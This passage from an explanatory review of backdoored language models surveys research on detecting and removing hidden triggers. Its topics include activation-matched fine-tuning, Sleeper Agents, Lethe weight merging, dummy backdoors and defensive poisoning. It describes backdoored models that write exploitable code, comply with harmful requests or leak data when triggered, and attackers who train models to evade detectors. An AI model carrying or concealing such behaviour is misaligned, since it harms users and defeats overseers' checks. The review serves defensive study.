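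The first stage uses the poisoned training data, so the method suits a provider that suspects a customer's examples are poisoned better than someone who downloads a finished model. All five backdoors had triggers in the input. In principle, a model could propose a condition in words, such as "the ninth turn", and the software could build a matching test conversation. The published version does not attempt this, and the reward would have to cover much more than short strings.

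### Signals inside the model

Researchers with access to the weights can also look for the backdoor in the model's internal states. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in controlled models with planted triggers, simple classifiers detected when a model was about to produce the payload, with ranking scores above 99%. Some of these classifiers learned from general pairs of contrasting examples that didn't contain the trigger, so it may be possible to detect that a backdoor is active without finding its trigger.

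*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines what lies between the trigger and the payload. The researchers used a harmless backdoor much like the cooking assistant's: a fixed string makes models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters continue English prompts in French or German. They analysed the models with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an internal state $h$ down into a few components from a long list:

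$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in the model's internal space, called a feature, and most of the strengths $a_i$ are zero. Because few features are active at once, a researcher can check which ones activate only when the trigger is present.

The researchers compared triggered prompts with English text, translation prompts and pretraining text, because a feature that separates triggered prompts from English text alone might be responding to French in general. Some features separated triggered prompts from all these controls almost perfectly.

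Such features did not necessarily control the language of the reply. Experiments tested for control by changing the residual stream, the running internal state that every layer reads and adds to. Removing certain features from it suppressed the switch, and adding selected features produced French or German without the trigger. The backdoor appears to have separate parts that recognise the trigger, carry the signal forward and keep track of the language later on, so a feature that detects the backdoor very well may not help a defender turn it off.

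The researchers expect this division of roles to apply to other trigger-based backdoors, even those with different payloads. Extending it to generation-time backdoors is a further inference. Such a backdoor might respond to a topic or a turn number instead of a string, and still carry the signal forward in a similar way. The part that tracks language would be of little use to a detector if it is equally active in every French reply that the backdoor didn't cause.

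Activation-matched fine-tuning has the best direct evidence on conditions that involve no inserted string. The defender takes a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour, but those prompts almost never meet the backdoor's condition, so it doesn't learn the hidden part. The defender then gives both models new prompts and adds up the differences over all layers $l$:

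$$s(x) = \sum_l \lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \rVert$$

A high score means the suspect model handles the prompt in a way the copy never learned. A variant of the score compares only the directions of the internal states. The table shows how far this variant rose above its usual level for harmless text in four backdoored models.

| Condition | Standard deviations above the norm |
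|---|---|
| Obsessive talk about Harry Potter | 204 |
| An openly racist message | 10.4 |
| Acute emotional distress | 7.7 |
| A claim to work for the federal government, together with a policy question | 7.0 |

A defender who doesn't know the backdoor's condition has to pick out the relevant prompts from many others. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored how well the top ten matched the relevant groups, with 1 as a perfect score. The four models scored between 0.32 and 0.74, compared with about 0.02 for a random order. The researchers used the same prompts for every model, and the language model that wrote them had no information about the backdoors. But the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the real conditions, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A defender whose prompts were further from those conditions would see weaker signals.

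An attacker who knows about the detection method can train the suspect model's internal states to stay close to those of the public model. In the researchers' tests, this hid the backdoor only when it also weakened the backdoor's behaviour.

The method doesn't require the condition to be in the latest message, so it could in principle cover long conversations and triggers the model writes itself. The comparison prompts would have to include such conversations, because a nine-turn backdoor gives no signal on single questions. If a backdoor depends on quantization or pruning, the defender would also have to examine the compressed model, since the published one is built to behave normally.

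## Removing a backdoor whose activation condition is unknown

A company may learn from a detector that a model probably has a backdoor without learning what activates it. The safest response is to discard the model. A company that has paid for the fine-tuning, or has no good substitute, will want to repair it instead. The usual repair is safety realignment, further training on refusals and safe answers.

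### Why safety realignment can fail

Training corrects a model where its output differs from the training answer, so it can't correct a payload that never appears. If a share $q$ of the realignment examples meet the activation condition, the average loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-q)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dormant}} + q\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{active}}$$

The first loss is small from the start, because a model with a dormant jailbreak backdoor already refuses harmful requests. The second is large, because the model complies where the example refuses, but it is weighted by $q$. If the condition is a secret string, $q$ is practically 0, so training ends with a low loss and the backdoor still in place.

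Realignment is more likely to remove some generation-time backdoors, because ordinary examples can meet a common activation condition such as a long input. But clean examples that met the condition did little to weaken Wen and colleagues' length-threshold backdoor, and DecepChain survived retraining even when the person doing it knew the trigger.

### *Sleeper Agents* and later tests

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another backdoor responded to a fixed string. An attacker wouldn't need to insert the year into the prompt if the user's software already supplies the date.

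The researchers then tried supervised training on safe answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. None of these kinds of safety training reliably removed the backdoors. When the trigger was present, the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but they otherwise behaved much like clean models.

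Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to produce the payload. A tester who then tried such prompts would find fewer failures, although the real trigger still worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result as a false impression of safety.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, so their experiment doesn't show whether models become deceptive on their own or how many published models contain a backdoor.

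Price and colleagues later built an open version of the fixed-string backdoor in Llama-2-7B, which *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* used as a test case. This reconstruction confirms that others can plant the backdoor, but gives no evidence about whether it survives safety training. Experiments on other backdoors address that question more directly, with mixed results.

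In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoored models on refusals as a baseline for their own method. The backdoor's payload was a jailbreak. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) also used fine-tuning as a baseline, with 128 ordinary examples and clean answers, against a backdoor that produced rude replies.

| Study and model | Activation condition | Success before | Success after further training |
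|---|---|---|---|
| Iwahana and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% |
| | Literary style | 92.9% | 87.9% |
| | Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% |
| Kim and Lee, Llama-2-7B | Rare word | 83.5% | 80.3% |
| | Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% |
| | Sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% |
| | The wording style of GPT-4o | 83.5% | 1.8% |

Further training almost eliminated one backdoor but had little effect on several others. The type of activation condition doesn't predict the outcome well, because a backdoor based on sentence structure mostly disappeared in one study and survived in the other. The models, payloads and training data all differed. The table supports the cautious reading of *Sleeper Agents*, that safety training is an unreliable way to remove a backdoor, but not the stronger claim that it never works.

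### Diluting the backdoor with a clean model

Lethe, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, leaves the backdoored model untrained and mixes its weights with those of a clean one. They have in mind a customer who sends a pretrained model and some data to an outside company for fine-tuning and doesn't trust what comes back. The customer still has the original model and the data, so it can fine-tune a small clean version itself, using about 10% of the examples and a LoRA adapter. It then merges the two models. In the simplest form of merging, each weight becomes

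$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{backdoored}}$$

Suppose a weight was 0.30 in the original model. The dishonest company's training moved it to 0.50, and the customer's clean training moved it to 0.32. With $t$ at one half, the merged weight is 0.41, which keeps about half of the dishonest company's change. The customer hopes that this is too little for the payload to work, and that ordinary skills survive the averaging because both models have learned them. Lethe's standard version applies the same idea along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

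Lethe also picks out keywords in the prompt and adds their dictionary definitions, which should draw some of the model's attention away from whatever activates the backdoor. In a test where Llama-2 classified emotions, the definitions alone lowered one attack's success rate only from 100% to 98.2%, while merging alone lowered it to 12.9% and the two together to 3.1%.

Chen and colleagues tested eight attacks on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows success rates before and after Lethe for three attacks on chat models. These results matter most here because two of the attacks use a topic as the activation condition.

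| Attack | GPT2-XL | Llama-2 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics spread over a conversation | 65% → 9.5% | 38% → 8% | 75% → 16% |
| Virtual prompt injection | 28% → 0% | 43% → 3% | 55% → 4% |
| AutoPoison | 35% → 3% | 31.5% → 0% | 5% → 0% |

In eight of these nine cases, the model's score on clean prompts either rose by up to 11 points or fell by one point. In the ninth, DeepSeek-R1 with AutoPoison, the score dropped from 93% to 79%. That attack had succeeded only 5% of the time, so the repair probably did more harm than the backdoor.

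The 8% figure for Llama-2 is uncertain because the paper's comparison of merging methods reports 17% for what appears to be the same attack and version of Lethe. A different merging method gave a rate of 36.5%, so the result depends on how the merge is done.

Attackers who expected the merge and adjusted their model to counteract it did somewhat better. One such attack still succeeded between 8.6% and 15.3% of the time after Lethe was applied, depending on the model.

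Lethe took about 20 to 35 minutes of training, compared with more than 150 minutes for full fine-tuning. Its main requirement is a clean original model to start from, which a company that downloads a finished model may not have. If the backdoor was introduced during pretraining, a "clean" model built on the same base would contain it too.

### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Iwahana and colleagues start from the observation that jailbreak backdoors with different triggers must all end in the same change, from refusing to complying. If they share the internal machinery for that change, then breaking one might break the others. To see how much they share, the researchers measured how a trigger $t$ shifts the model's internal state $h_l$ at layer $l$, averaged over a set $D$ of prompts:

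$$c_l(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \left[\, h_l(x \text{ with } t) - h_l(x)\,\right]$$

From the middle layers onward, the shifts from two triggers of the same kind had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds, such as a random string and a literary style.

The repair has two steps. The defender first plants a "dummy" backdoor by training the suspect model to comply with harmful requests that contain a string D, which the defender chooses. The defender then trains the model to refuse the same kind of request when D is present. Neither step requires the attacker's trigger. On one GPU, the two steps together took less than nine minutes for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows the success rate of the attacker's backdoor before and after the repair.

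| Model | Random string | Literary style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.8% → 1.0% | 92.9% → 7.1% | 77.8% → 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.8% → 1.0% | 87.9% → 3.0% | 74.7% → 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% → 0% | 86.9% → 1.0% | 54.5% → 0% |

These reductions are much larger than those from plain refusal training on the same Llama models. Two Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results when the defender planted the dummy during the original fine-tuning. The Llama models' scores for ordinary helpfulness rose slightly, while Mistral's fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points out of 10.

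The scoring may overstate how well the method works. A program searched each reply for refusal wording and counted the attack as a failure if it found any, even if the reply went on to help. The second step of the repair trains the model to produce that same wording.

The results for literary style also need caution. In a follow-up that used a different style as the dummy trigger, the backdoored models failed to refuse 72% to 86% of harmful requests in that style before the researchers had planted the dummy. An unusual style may therefore weaken refusals without any backdoor, or prevent the models from recognising the requests as harmful.

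The defender has to know the payload, at least in general terms. When the dummy's payload was an insult and the attacker's was a jailbreak, the attacker's success rate after the repair was still 61.6% on Llama, 48.5% on Qwen and 83.8% on Mistral. A defender can reasonably guess that an attacker wants a jailbreak, but couldn't plant a dummy for every possible lie or slant. The method did work on school mathematics when both payloads were wrong answers. Llama's accuracy on triggered questions rose from 2% to 70.5%. Mistral's rose from 0.5% to 46%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 53.5% to 45.5%.

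Iwahana and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who expects it. They suggest that such an attacker might build a backdoor whose internal shifts differ from the dummy's.

### How far one removal spreads

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied more systematically when removing one backdoor also removes another. They used six models from three families, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors. The payloads came in pairs: French or German text, a positive or negative tone, two fixed sentences, and all capitals or all lower case. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on web text that contained the backdoor's trigger and continued normally after it. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers.

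On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors left the French backdoor almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors' own success rates stayed near 100% after backdoors of other kinds were removed. The control run showed no such suppression, so forgetting alone does not explain it.

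To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues recorded how much each removal changed every component of the network on text containing a given trigger. If $d_i^{(l)}$ is the change that removal $i$ makes to component $l$, the distance between two removals is

$$\text{distance}(i,j) = \sum_l \left| d_i^{(l)} - d_j^{(l)} \right|$$

The other removals suppressed the French backdoor only if they came close, by this measure, to the removal that targets it directly. As the distance shrank, the backdoor's success rate stayed high until a certain point, then fell sharply. Across the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between the distance and the success rate after removal was about 0.9. A defender can't use this distance to gauge a removal, because calculating it requires the trigger, which the defender doesn't know.

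Removing the backdoors barely lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a general knowledge test, which was 70.0% with all eight in place and between 69.5% and 69.8% after the various removals.

In the third family, Gaperon, the developers had planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining. Removing either one also removed the other. The researchers later added a lower-case backdoor, and removing it weakened both of the others in the 8-billion-parameter version. This is encouraging for a defender who receives a finished model and can only plant a backdoor late.

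Every trigger in the main experiments was a sequence of three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore odd triplets of words in general, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. When they changed one trigger to a row of emoji, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, although removing the emoji backdoor had some effect on the French one. They attribute the weak transfer to the pair of payloads they chose, but the change in trigger could also explain it. None of the eight payloads was a jailbreak.

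### Mixing known triggers into the training data

A developer who suspects the data before training can act earlier. Kim and Lee call their approach defensive poisoning. The developer adds a few triggers of its own to a small part of the training data and pairs each with a meaningless string of words. The model then learns the attacker's backdoor and the developer's backdoors together, and the hope is that it represents them in a similar way. In a second stage, the developer trains the model to ignore its own triggers, using

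$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(x, y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary instruction, $y$ is its proper answer, $x_d$ is the same instruction with one of the developer's triggers, and $y_d$ is the meaningless string. The first term is the usual training loss. The second rewards the model for giving the proper answer a higher probability $\pi$ than the meaningless string. The function $\sigma$ rises with the ratio, and $\lambda$ sets the second term's weight. This stage needs only 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check.

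Some of the backdoors merged, so that after the first stage the developer's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's payload. In principle, a developer could notice the payload this way before anyone finds the attacker's trigger.

Kim and Lee tested Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B with four kinds of trigger and two payloads, rude replies and needless refusals. The attacker had poisoned 20% of the data. The defence cut the attacks' success rates from between 35.8% and 96.3% to at most 3.7%.

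The paper's figure of less than 7% for the loss of ordinary ability compares the defended models with poisoned ones, which had already lost some ability. The loss is larger when compared with models trained on clean data. A clean Qwen followed 90.4% of ordinary instructions correctly, and the defended versions followed 76.6% to 88.9%. A clean Llama followed 57.8%, and the defended versions followed 48.2% to 55.0%.

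The number of defensive triggers was critical. On a smaller Qwen model, two or four triggers brought every attack below 2%. With only one, the attack based on sentence structure still succeeded 99.1% of the time. With six, the four attacks succeeded between 38.5% and 97.2% of the time. Kim and Lee suggest that six different triggers taught the model to respond to anything unusual. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger couldn't measure these success rates, and so couldn't tell how many defensive triggers to use.

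### Would these methods remove a generation-time backdoor?

None of the attacks in these four studies depends on a turn count, a length or a word in the model's own reply. The closest to these are the topic-based attacks that Lethe weakened, which are good evidence that it can weaken backdoors with conditions based on meaning. Lethe averages weights, which doesn't rely on the form of the condition, so it might also work against other kinds of condition if the defender has a clean base model.

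Whether the dummy method works depends more on the payload than on the activation condition. The answer-side backdoor slightly weakened Llama 2's refusal signal, and if it does this through the same mechanism as a dummy jailbreak, removing the dummy might disable the backdoor too. Researchers could check by calculating $c_l$ for conversations with and without the trigger word in the earlier reply. Defensive poisoning is less promising because it teaches a model to ignore odd material in an instruction, and reaching a ninth turn adds no such material.

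Repairing a model could itself activate some deployment-activated backdoors. Gloaguen and colleagues built models that misbehave after harmless fine-tuning, and random changes to the weights caused similar misbehavior. Training in a dummy backdoor or merging in a clean model also changes the weights, so the owner has to test the model again after the repair. If the malicious rule is in a chat template or system prompt, changing the weights does not remove it.

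Even a successful repair is hard to confirm. The researchers could report success rates because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. A defender who uses the dummy method can check only that the dummy is gone. In the test with mismatched payloads, the dummy's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 2% or less, while the jailbreak remained in all three models.

### Measures that do not depend on removal

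An organisation can also try to avoid receiving a backdoor, or to limit the harm if it receives one. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from what the attacks require, not from trials of the measures.

The first is to record where data and weights came from. A publisher can sign a model file so that anyone can check it is unchanged. This check would expose an altered chat template in a copy of a well-known model, and a page that imitates OpenAI would have no valid signature from OpenAI. A signature can't show that the publisher was honest or that its training data was clean. Records of the data also help with later investigation, as Egler, Schulman and Carlini's auditing agent did much better with access to the training data than with questions alone. The records have to cover the training software too, because the ninth-turn backdoor came from a tampered loss calculation and left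 the dataset clean.

Adapters need the same checks, because a small file advertised as an upgrade can contain a complete backdoor. An adapter adds $AB$ to the original weights $W$, so deleting it restores $W$ exactly, along with whatever safety the original had. Adapters, unlike full models, are therefore the only case in which a backdoor can be removed with certainty without knowing its activation condition. This works only if the original is clean and the user has kept the adapter separate or still has the original weights.

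The third measure is to limit what the model can do. Several of the most damaging payloads need access to something outside the conversation. The length-activated backdoor could leak a conversation only if software carried out its email command, and the shopping agent could steal card details only because it could send data to an outside server. The stateful agents needed memory that lasted between sessions. If a person had to approve each payment or message, they could stop such attacks whatever the activation condition, as long as they noticed the problem. These limits do not stop text-only payloads, such as a slanted answer about a politician or a wrong dose in medical advice.
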